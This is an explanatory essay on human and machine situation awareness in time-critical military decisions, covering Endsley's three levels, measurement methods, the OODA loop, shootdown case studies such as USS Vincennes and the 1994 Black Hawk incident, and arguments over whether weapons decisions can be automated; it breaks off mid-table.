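# Human and machine situation awareness in time-critical military decisions, and how far the decision itself can be automated

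## What is situation awareness, and what is claimed about it?

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers began to study it closely in the late 1980s, mostly in fighter pilots, and have since measured it in air traffic controllers, nurses, drivers, submariners and nuclear plant operators. Armed forces care about it because a commander or weapons operator may have only minutes or seconds to identify an unfamiliar object and decide whether to attack it. They are now giving parts of that work to machines, largely because people are often too slow. Many writers on military AI still hold that only people can make decisions that depend on a grasp of the whole situation.

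### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, applies it to combat. A person with situation awareness perceives the relevant elements "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future.

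An air defence operator on a warship sees a new aircraft on her radar display. At the first level, perception, she notes its position, altitude, speed and heading, and that it has not answered a radio call. At the second level, comprehension, she works out from these that the aircraft is outside the airline routes and descending towards the ship, so it may be hostile or it may be an airliner in trouble. At the third level, projection, she estimates that if the aircraft holds its course, it will be close enough to attack in about two minutes.

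The levels differ in difficulty. Endsley and Jones point out that a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still fail to understand what it means. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley lists things a combat pilot needs to know, including an aircraft's identity, type and capabilities, how imminent the threat is, what the other side intends, and how far to trust the information. According to *TEWA decision support*, a review of methods for evaluating threats and assigning weapons to them, a target's capability is fairly easy to assess, but its intent is much more subjective, and analysts have to infer it from cues such as the target's speed.

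Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, stress that situation awareness means knowing what is critical to the task rather than everything, so the operator and a helicopter pilot about to take off from the deck need to know different things about the same aircraft.

Endsley's model also separates awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the decision and from performance. She calls the process of reaching that state "situation assessment", a distinction that *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) explains. The operator can identify the aircraft correctly and still choose badly, perhaps because she misunderstands her orders, or she can misidentify it and get lucky. Green and colleagues therefore call the link between awareness and performance probabilistic,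 and warn testers against inferring good awareness from a good result. Consistent with this, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two.

In practice, awareness and decision can be hard to separate. Endsley and Jones cite a 1993 study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, who relied in 95% of them on recognising the kind of situation they were in. This recognition tends to bring a familiar response to mind almost at once, so how commanders classify a situation largely determines what they decide. If software has already labelled an aircraft "hostile", the operator may have little influence over the decision, even with the formal right to make it.

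Some researchers doubt the concept itself. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines fourteen systematic reviews, all of which refer to Endsley's definition, but also records a long dispute about it. One critic called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object that perception, comprehension and projection are too intertwined to separate, because what people expect to see affects where they look. A third group attributes awareness to the whole system of people and equipment. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether the operator or the radar software is aware of an aircraft.

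Endsley's version has a practical advantage for comparing people with machines because it produces questions with right and wrong answers. It also does not mention consciousness. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of research on awareness in AI systems, uses the same three levels and gives the example of a surveillance system that combines sound and video to infer that the wind, not an intruder, made a noise.

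### How researchers measure it

Endsley devised the most thoroughly validated method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions at each level, such as where the unknown aircraft was, whether it was on an airline route and which ship it will reach first. The score is the share of correct answers.

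The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has time, and the experimenter records how long she takes to answer correctly. The display stays visible, so she can look things up, but an operator with good awareness is expected to answer faster.

Moens and colleagues report how often each method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. These percentages rest on the assumption that the predicted differences were real. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SPAM with SAGAT, which she invented. Green and colleagues, who draw on her review and on a separate 2022 meta-analysis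 by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, conclude that the two methods predict performance about equally well.

Each method has weaknesses. *Measuring Driver Perception* objects that freezing the task tests what people can recall, so it misses what they have forgotten and what they respond to but cannot report. Freezing is also hard to use outside a simulator. Reviewers disagree about whether the interruption does harm. Some say it may alter awareness and performance, but in one review, none of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect found it. In the same review, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM hurt performance or added to workload. People can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM can miss the busy moments, which are often the ones of interest.

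The easiest way to measure situation awareness is to have operators rate their own after an exercise, using a questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between these ratings and the results of SAGAT or SPAM. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who did well tend to rate their awareness highly whether or not they understood the situation. Even so, Green and colleagues report that most measurements in operational testing, the last trials before a military system enters service, come from surveys. A manufacturer's or army's claim that a new system "improves situational awareness" may therefore be based on users feeling better informed.

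### From awareness to action

Military writers usually describe the path from seeing to acting with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. He was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, but sketched the loop only in the early 1990s. In Endsley and Jones's account, forces observe through people, sensors and intelligence, and orient by interpreting what they observe using experience and culture. Commanders then decide on a course of action, meaning a plan of who does what, when and with what. Finally, units in the field act, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Situation awareness covers the observe and orient stages.

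The attraction of the loop is speed. Endsley and Jones note that in the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition produced a new plan for its air attacks every 72 hours, where such cycles had typically taken weeks, and they count this among the main reasons for its success. But a side that acts quickly can still orient wrongly and shoot down an airliner. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) rejects the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as an oversimplification, though enthusiasts often summarise Boyd's thinking that way.

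The whole loop must finish within the time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of an event and the last moment at which acting still helps. Suppose the ship's radar detects the aircraft at 60 kilometres, the aircraft approaches at 300 metres per second, and the ship must fire before the aircraft comes within 15 kilometres. The aircraft covers those 45 kilometres in 150 seconds, so the time budget is 150 seconds.

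A machine can take over some parts of the loop without taking over the rest. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguished four stages of a task that designers can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, from none to full. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

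| The operator's task | Endsley | Boyd | Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the aircraft and its speed, height and heading | Perception | Observe | Gathering information |
| Work out what it probably is | Comprehension | Orient | Analysing information |
| Foresee where it will be in two minutes | Projection | Orient | Analysing information |
| Choose whether to wait, warn or fire | Decision | Decide | Choosing |
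| Launch the missile | Performance | Act | Acting |

Endsley divides the decision itself into generating options and selecting one. This matters for decision support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides, because the software may generate the options from which the person selects. How people behave when a machine automates one stage and leaves them the next is an empirical question.

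### Automated, autonomous, and in or out of the loop

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how they reason, though people often use the two words as synonyms. An automated system follows fixed if-then rules, so the same input always gives the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilities to estimate what is happening and which action is best, and it may respond differently to the same input. By Cummings's definitions, software that sounds an alarm whenever an unidentified aircraft comes within 40 kilometres is automated, while software that weighs speed, route and radio silence to estimate a 70% chance of attack is autonomous.

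Calling a system "automated" or "autonomous" does not settle how much authority a person keeps. A crude rule-based system can run with no human in the loop, and a sophisticated autonomous one can wait for permission every time. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until the operator approves. With a human on the loop, it will fire unless she vetoes it in time. With a human out of the loop, she can neither approve nor veto. Aviation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a pilot who has lost track of what the automation is doing. An operator whose approval is required can still be out of the loop in this second sense.

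### The claim and its three readings

The general claim is that machines can take over routine work but only people can do the higher-level tasks that need situation awareness. *AI would have failed to protect Mosul*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that AI can help in familiar and predictable combat but struggles with novel situations and "cannot replace human decision-making". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the division of labour that tends to go with this view, in which software handles technical and tactical detail and people spend more time on strategic choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

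Cummings explains more fully what "higher-level" means by extending a scale by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. The scale starts with skills, such as keeping an aircraft level, and then moves up to rules, such as working through the checklist when a fire light comes on. The next level is knowledge-based reasoning, for situations that no rule quite fits, and the top level is expertise, the quick judgment of an experienced person under great uncertainty. Skills are the easiest to automate, and the advantage shifts from machines to people as uncertainty grows.

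"Only people can do it" might mean that machines do it worse today, that they could never do it, or that they shouldn't. Each meaning can apply to awareness, to the decision, or to both. For example, someone might trust a machine to identify an aircraft but still want an officer to decide whether to fire.

In 2017, Cummings wrote that intuition and true expertise were beyond computers "for now". Part of her evidence was that image-recognition programs reached only 60–70% accuracy when sorting pictures into 1,000 categories. Later systems have far exceeded that figure, so a claim like this needs retesting whenever the machines change. A fair test would give trained people and machines the same sensor data and the same time limit, and score both against the truth. It would also have to include situations unlike any in the machine's training. According to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence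 in war*, machines may well be able to replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, so success on such a problem is weak evidence about poorly defined problems with little data. The claim would stand for now if people kept outperforming machines on those harder problems, and would fall, at least for the task tested, if machines matched them.

No test result can establish that machines could never have situation awareness, since a later machine may succeed where earlier ones failed. The claim needs an argument that names something machines necessarily lack and shows that situation awareness requires it. The unpredictability of war is not enough, because it limits people as well. A single machine that reliably did a task requiring situation awareness would refute the claim, provided both sides had agreed beforehand on what the task was. Otherwise, a defender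 of the claim could always reply that the task never needed situation awareness.

The claim that machines ought not to decide is a legal and moral one. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025) argues that the existing law of armed conflict arguably requires humans to do certain kinds of thinking themselves when they carry out their obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise wants states to design and use decision support systems so that humans remain responsible for decisions in hostilities. A machine that never misidentified an aircraft could still fail this standard. The claim has to be judged on treaty texts, state practice, and arguments about who can answer for a death, and performance figures matter only indirectly. If people made many more fatal mistakes than machines, a rule that reserved the decision for people would lead to more deaths, and its defenders would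 have to argue that the rule was worth those deaths. They would also have to address the case of an operator who formally obeys the rule by approving every launch but has no time to understand any of them.

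## How well do people grasp a situation and decide within seconds or minutes?

In the extreme case, an operator approves every launch without time to understand any of them. How close a real crew comes to this depends first on how much time it has, which for some weapons can be calculated with simple geometry.

### The time budget against a sea-skimming missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. The distance in kilometres at which they come into view is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres:

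4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes about 32 seconds.

The crew has less time than that, because they need to destroy the missile at a distance from the ship. Suppose they want to hit it at least 5 kilometres away, and their own missile averages 1,000 metres per second. They then have to fire within about 70 seconds of the slower missile's appearance, or within 22 seconds of the faster one's. Before firing, they have to notice the missile, make sure it isn't a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and get permission to use it.

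Doubling the height of the radar mast adds only about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile more than 370 kilometres away, which would give the crew about 20 minutes. Whether people are too slow therefore depends partly on where the sensors are.

### Reacting and choosing

Human reflexes take little of this time. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot. That is about 2% of a 22-second window. The lag matters more when a gun has to hit a missile in its last few seconds of flight, and it is one reason militaries let some defensive weapons fire automatically.

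Choosing between several responses takes a little longer. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that choice time grows with the logarithm of the number of options:

T = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time needed to see the signal and move, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the options. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, which are plausible laboratory values, a choice between two options takes 0.35 seconds and a choice between eight takes 0.65 seconds. When some signals are likelier than others, the average information per signal, Σ p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each signal, replaces log₂(n). People respond more slowly to unlikely signals, so an operator who sees thousands of harmless aircraft for every attacker is likely to respond more slowly to the attacker.

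The Hick-Hyman law describes practised responses to clear signals, such as pressing the key below whichever lamp lights up. Even with 16 options, the values above give a response time of less than a second. A crew spends most of its time working out what the signal is, which the formula doesn't cover.

### How experts decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s about decisions they had made under pressure. He had expected them to weigh at least two options, but most said they hadn't compared any. He called what they did recognition-primed decision-making.

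In Klein's account, an experienced commander recognizes a fire as a familiar kind and so knows which cues matter, what to expect next, what the crew can hope to achieve and how people normally respond. He imagines carrying out the normal response, adjusts it if he foresees a problem, and turns to the next most typical response if no adjustment works. He takes the first one that seems good enough. Endsley and Jones cite decisions by naval commanders, who nearly always relied on recognition and appear to have worked in much the same way.

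The commander decides quickly because he considers one option at a time, but if he misclassifies the situation, the wrong response comes to mind just as quickly. His main protection is noticing when events don't fit his understanding of the situation. Klein tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed, and soon after the crew left, the floor they had been standing on collapsed.

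### When does intuition deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had spent his studying its successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players tend to meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

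Nobody has a good way to count how often war meets these conditions, so the answer is a matter of judgment. Kahneman and Klein listed warfare, alongside poker, as uncertain but regular enough to reward skill. Aircraft and missiles are bound by physics, so operators can learn what a given type looks like on a screen, and routine traffic gives them plenty of practice.

Judging intent is harder, because an enemy gains by breaking whatever pattern the operators have learned. Attacks are also rare. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that at least 1,775 airline flights passed through a single control centre by the Persian Gulf in one week of July 1988. The last confirmed attack on a ship by the Iranian air force had come five months earlier. When a crew holds fire and the aircraft turns away, the crew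 usually never learns what the pilot intended. Exercises can supply the missing feedback, but only on attacks that their designers thought of.

An experienced operator's quick sense of what an object is physically doing probably deserves a good deal of trust, but their sense that it is about to attack deserves much less.

### Where awareness breaks down

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley (1996) sorted the awareness errors in pilots' reports of aviation incidents by level. About 76% were failures of perception, in which pilots missed or misread something, often because they were attending to something else. Another 20% were failures of comprehension, and 3% were failures of projection.

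Anaesthetists also work with displays, alarms and sudden emergencies. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), two experts reviewed 200 consecutive cases from a German system where hospital staff can anonymously report mistakes and near misses. They found an awareness error in 163 cases (81.5%). Perception failed in 38% of all cases, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12%. Perception failures therefore made up about 47% of the awareness errors, well below the figure for pilots.

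In one case, two drug pumps were running with their syringes swapped, and the drug name on the display was too small to notice. In another, someone gave a patient ketamine at 50 milligrams per millilitre, the usual strength for sedation, although the order was for 1 milligram per millilitre. The first was an error of perception and the second an error of comprehension, because the information was available but the person fell back on what was normal.

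The 81.5% is a share of voluntarily reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often anaesthetists lose track of a patient. The split between levels is also uncertain, because the two experts agreed on whether there had been an awareness error in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 67%. Where errors were linked, they counted only the most basic one, which biases the split toward perception. Errors were about as common in routine cases as in emergencies, where time pressure is greater, but only about 40 of the cases were emergencies.

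Failures of perception can persist even with better sensors, because the sensors can bring in more data than people can attend to. Endsley and Jones note that the coalition's command centre in the 1991 Gulf War could handle 152,000 messages a day, or nearly two every second.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late. Fogarty and his team later compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

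| Time (GMT) | The aircraft, according to the ship's tapes | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km away at 1,900 m, climbing | A supervisor sees a code associated with Iranian F-14s, and word spreads that the aircraft is one |
| 06:51 | 54 km away at 2,100 m, climbing | The ship reports that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
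| 06:52 | 37 km away at 3,000 m, climbing | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 30 km away at 3,400 m, climbing | Late in this minute an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 19 km away at 3,900 m, climbing | The ship launches two missiles; several of the crew later recall an altitude of about 2,400 m |

The missiles killed all 290 people on board. The ship had tracked the aircraft for about seven minutes, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of them. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than one minute to decide.

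The first serious mistake came well before that minute. The crew had to manually adjust the device that reads identification codes so that it followed the aircraft, but the supervisor had left it set to the area around Bandar Abbas. It may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The F-14 code appeared only once, and the ship's main system recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The crew had nearly four minutes to notice the discrepancy.

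The altitude reports are harder to explain, since it takes no expertise to see whether a number is rising or falling. Crist concluded that the operator's screen must have shown the opposite of what he was reporting. The medical specialists who examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects data that don't fit it. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the same figures on his own console. "I reacted to people", he told the investigators, meaning colleagues he had found reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser. His large display was showing the gunboats, and it couldn't show altitude in real time.

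The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle, also saw the aircraft. Two sailors took it for a flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged it no threat. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them. Still, their judgment suggests that the information was good enough for a crew not already expecting an attack to judge the aircraft correctly.

The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had been told. The US military was judging itself, however, and did not have the airliner's flight recorder. Crowe's first public account had also wrongly described the aircraft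 as diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data throughout. Crowe pointed out that its makers had never offered it as a way to identify aircraft types, so the crew had to make that judgment.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

The *Vincennes* crew had little time, but two US F-15 pilots made a similar mistake on 14 April 1994 when they had plenty. They were patrolling northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights to protect the Kurds. The fullest account is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress by its investigative agency, the GAO.

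Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already in the zone, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, knew the helicopters were there, but the F-15 pilots did not. They expected their jets to be the first aircraft in the area that day, and their flight orders listed the helicopters' times only as "as required".

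The pilots picked up slow-moving contacts on radar and queried them electronically. The lead pilot briefly got a friendly reply in one mode, which he attributed to a fault, but he got no other replies. The Air Force's accident board blamed the missing replies on the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but GAO found that on some attempts the F-15s should have displayed a reply whatever the code was, and nobody has established why they didn't.

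The pilots told the AWACS crew twice that they had unknown contacts, and nobody in the crew mentioned the Black Hawks. The AWACS had been receiving friendly signals from the helicopters for several minutes, including two minutes without a break. By the last two minutes, the symbols on its screens were too close together for the crew to tell the aircraft apart.

Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once to look. The lead pilot had them in view for three or four seconds and his wingman, who was further away, for two or three. Both flew too fast, too high or too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings, and the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks resembled the weapon-carrying wings of an Iraqi Hind. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them. Each pilot fired one missile, and all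 26 people on the helicopters died.

GAO's evidence suggests that the pilots were not short of time, although Technology and Society uses the case to illustrate what time pressure does to human judgment. The helicopters threatened nobody and were slow enough that, according to the officer directing the mission, the F-15s could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them inside the zone. Standing orders required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to a commander on board the AWACS, in order to slow such encounters down. The pilots did not contact the commander, who knew of the intercept but didn't expect them to fire so soon.

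Rivalry may explain some of the haste. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass", but an extra minute would have helped only if the pilots had chosen to use it.

One official inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown, according to Technology and Society, so the two men's eyesight was only part of the cause. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, treat it as a failure of control at every level of the organisation. The knowledge that would have saved the helicopters was available through a radio call, so each pilot's own awareness leaves much of the shootdown unexplained.

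### More recent shootdowns

Much of this happened again in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy Super Hornets for Houthi anti-ship missiles as the jets were about to land on their carrier. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

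TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system that should have identified the jets was not working, and that the crew on watch did not know it. The cruiser had sailed with its carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and the US Navy blamed this lack of joint training, among other things. The investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness". Unlike the officers who reviewed the *Vincennes* case, they concluded that his decision was wrong given the information available to him.

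On 2 March 2026 the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to apparent friendly fire, according to a same-day report, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026). All six crew members survived. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti forces. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026).

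Nobody can work out an error rate from these cases, because a correct decision to hold fire leaves little trace. The day before Rogers fired, USS *Halsey* warned off an Iranian F-14, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Crews can also err by waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the crew did not fire back. The United States then made clear to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. That presumably reduced the risk of another attack like the one on the *Stark* but raised the risk of another mistaken shootdown like the one by the *Vincennes*, so any comparison between crews and machines has to count both kinds of mistake.

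## Why do some hold that only people can make the hard decisions?

People who want humans to make the hardest military decisions don't usually claim that humans are reliable. In her Technology and Society essay, Mary Cummings stressed how error-prone people are but concluded that they should keep identifying moving and unexpected targets, because machines were worse at it. Other writers argue from logic, economics, the unpredictability of war or the meaning of the word "awareness". Some of their premises depend on how good machines were when they wrote, and others would hold however much machines improved.

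### Machines fall behind as uncertainty grows

Cummings's scale of skills, rules, knowledge and expertise ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill. An autopilot does it by comparing the aircraft's actual state with the intended one and correcting the difference, a process engineers can write as equations. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, follows a rule when it lands itself after losing contact with its operators.

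Rules fail when something happens that their writers didn't foresee. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) describes how a Russian jet dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 drone in 2023 and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and time delays prevented its remote operators from stepping in.

Cummings's example of knowledge-based reasoning is the 2009 Hudson River landing. Birds disabled both engines of an airliner just after take-off from New York, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to work out in his head whether he could glide to a runway. He decided he couldn't and landed on the river, and all 155 people on board survived. According to Cummings, no autopilot of the time could have responded that way.

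Her example of expertise is a factory in Iraq that the United States bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. A sign there said in English that the factory made baby milk, but the United States called the sign a ruse to hide a biological weapons plant. Whoever decided to bomb it had to consider what the factory had produced before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. The example is awkward for her argument because people made the decision, and whether they were right is still in dispute.

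Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions to use weapons often arise in situations that no stored rule quite fits.
2. A good decision in such a situation takes knowledge-based reasoning or expertise.
3. Machines can follow rules but can't yet reason at those levels.
4. So, for now, people should make those decisions.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a claim about current machines. In 2019 Cummings called it "far too premature" to say that machines would never cope with the uncertainty of a battlefield. She added that if they proved better than people, militaries would be obliged to use them, subject to strict certification. She already prefers machines where uncertainty is low. For example, she thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile hits a mapped building much more accurately than a pilot can.

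Crashes involving self-driving cars give her third premise some support. When a large truck needs to reverse at a junction to make a tight turn, human drivers behind it understand and back up. Cummings found several crash reports in which a self-driving car stayed where it was and the truck hit it. In 2023 another self-driving car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had effectively filtered out the rear half.

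The best reply is that a task has no fixed place on the scale, because uncertainty depends on what the decision-maker can observe. Cummings notes that navigation is harder for a car than for a drone, partly because the car's sensors are less reliable and it faces more obstacles. Similarly, the *Vincennes* crew was confused about whether the airliner was climbing, while the ship's computer only had to compare two altitude readings. Better sensors can turn a problem that needs an expert into a simple calculation. They would help less with the baby milk factory, where the decision depended on what was inside the building and what the people who put up the sign intended.

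### Machines can't infer the best explanation

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that the human advantage lies in orientation, the second stage of Boyd's loop. Boyd held that people orient themselves using their heredity, culture and earlier experience, and that this affects what they notice as well as what they decide. Johnson argues that a program trained on past data lacks that wider context, so people have to decide when circumstances have changed enough to make the data misleading. He adds that people, unlike machines, can use abduction.

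Abduction means reasoning from a puzzling fact to the explanation that would best account for it. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a warship and not answering the radio. Someone using induction would generalise from earlier cases and conclude that the aircraft is probably harmless, because nearly every aircraft that came this way was. Someone using deduction would apply the rule that airliners transmit a civilian code and conclude that the ship should be receiving one if this is an airliner with working equipment. Someone using abduction might suggest that the aircraft has lost electrical power and is looking for help, even if they have never come across such a case.

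Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, turn this into an argument that is meant to hold permanently:

1. Command decisions require abduction, in tactics as well as strategy.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can substitute for the other.
4. So machine learning will be of limited use in command, and more data or computing power won't fix that.

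The argument extends beyond generals. *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, Angry Planet's interview with the two men, lists "Targeting things is a command decision" among its topics, so they would presumably apply the argument to a ship's captain with 22 seconds to fire.

The first premise fits poorly with Klein's account of quick decisions. Experienced commanders rely on recognition built from many past cases, which looks at least as much like induction as abduction. Klein's fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of the house before he had any explanation for what was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University, describes deduction from an enemy's doctrine and induction from its recent operations as the foundation of military intelligence. Abduction may still be essential when a situation is new, but it can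 also go wrong. The *Vincennes* crew explained what they saw as an attacking F-14 and kept to that explanation when the altitude readings didn't fit.

The second premise conflates how a system learns with what it can do once it has learned. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit many examples, which is a form of induction. A model trained this way might still be able to propose several explanations for new facts and pick the best. Medical diagnosis is a natural way to test this, since doctors reason from symptoms to the disease that would explain them. Cummings cites research in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, got between 43% and 68% of complex eye diagnoses right, while trainee doctors did far better. The result suggests that GPT-4 was worse at abduction than people, but it's hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 was incapable of it.

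Hunter and Bowen could answer that GPT-4 had seen similar cases in its training data and was only matching them. That's a fair objection, and researchers can address it by testing GPT-4 on cases unlike any in the data. If someone still insisted that a correct explanation of a new case didn't count because the machine had reached it in the wrong way, that claim would do little to help a navy decide whom or what to trust with identifying aircraft.

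Those who doubt machines also disagree about what machines lack. In 2017 Cummings named induction, forming general rules from particular cases, as the human strength that computers couldn't match. Hunter and Bowen think induction is the only thing machine learning does. Part of the trouble is that "AI" covers very different systems, a complaint Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make in *Stop Saying "AI"*. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the defence software company Palantir. It uses machine learning to find objects in images, rules written by its users to trigger alerts, and a language interface to answer questions. An argument about induction applies to the machine learning but not to the users' rules.

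Johnson is less sure than Hunter and Bowen that the gap is permanent. He calls the technical weaknesses of machine learning "structural" in his article, but in a summary for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he treats whether AI will trail, match or surpass human intelligence as speculative.

### Someone has to set the aims

In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022) divide a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information such as what an object is or where it will go, and judgment, which determines how much each possible outcome matters. They treat modern AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and argue that it raises demand for the human judgment needed to use them, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

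A simple calculation shows why a decision needs both. Suppose a captain must either fire at an unidentified aircraft or hold fire, and the probability that it is attacking is p. Holding fire against a real attacker costs M, and firing at an innocent aircraft costs F. The expected cost of holding fire is p × M, and the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × F. Firing is the lesser evil when:

p > F / (F + M)

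Suppose a mistaken shot kills 290 people, as happened with the *Vincennes*, and a missed attack kills 37, as happened with the *Stark*. A captain who counted every life equally would have to be at least 89% sure that he was under attack before firing. If he gave his own sailors' lives five times the weight of the passengers', 61% would be enough. Better radar and software can improve his estimate of the probability of an attack, but they can't determine how he should weigh the lives.

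Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that people can sometimes make the judgment in advance and leave the rest to a machine. In their earlier Brookings essay, they sort military tasks by whether this is possible and how much relevant data exists.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Aims that people can define in advance | Automation works well, as in logistics | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
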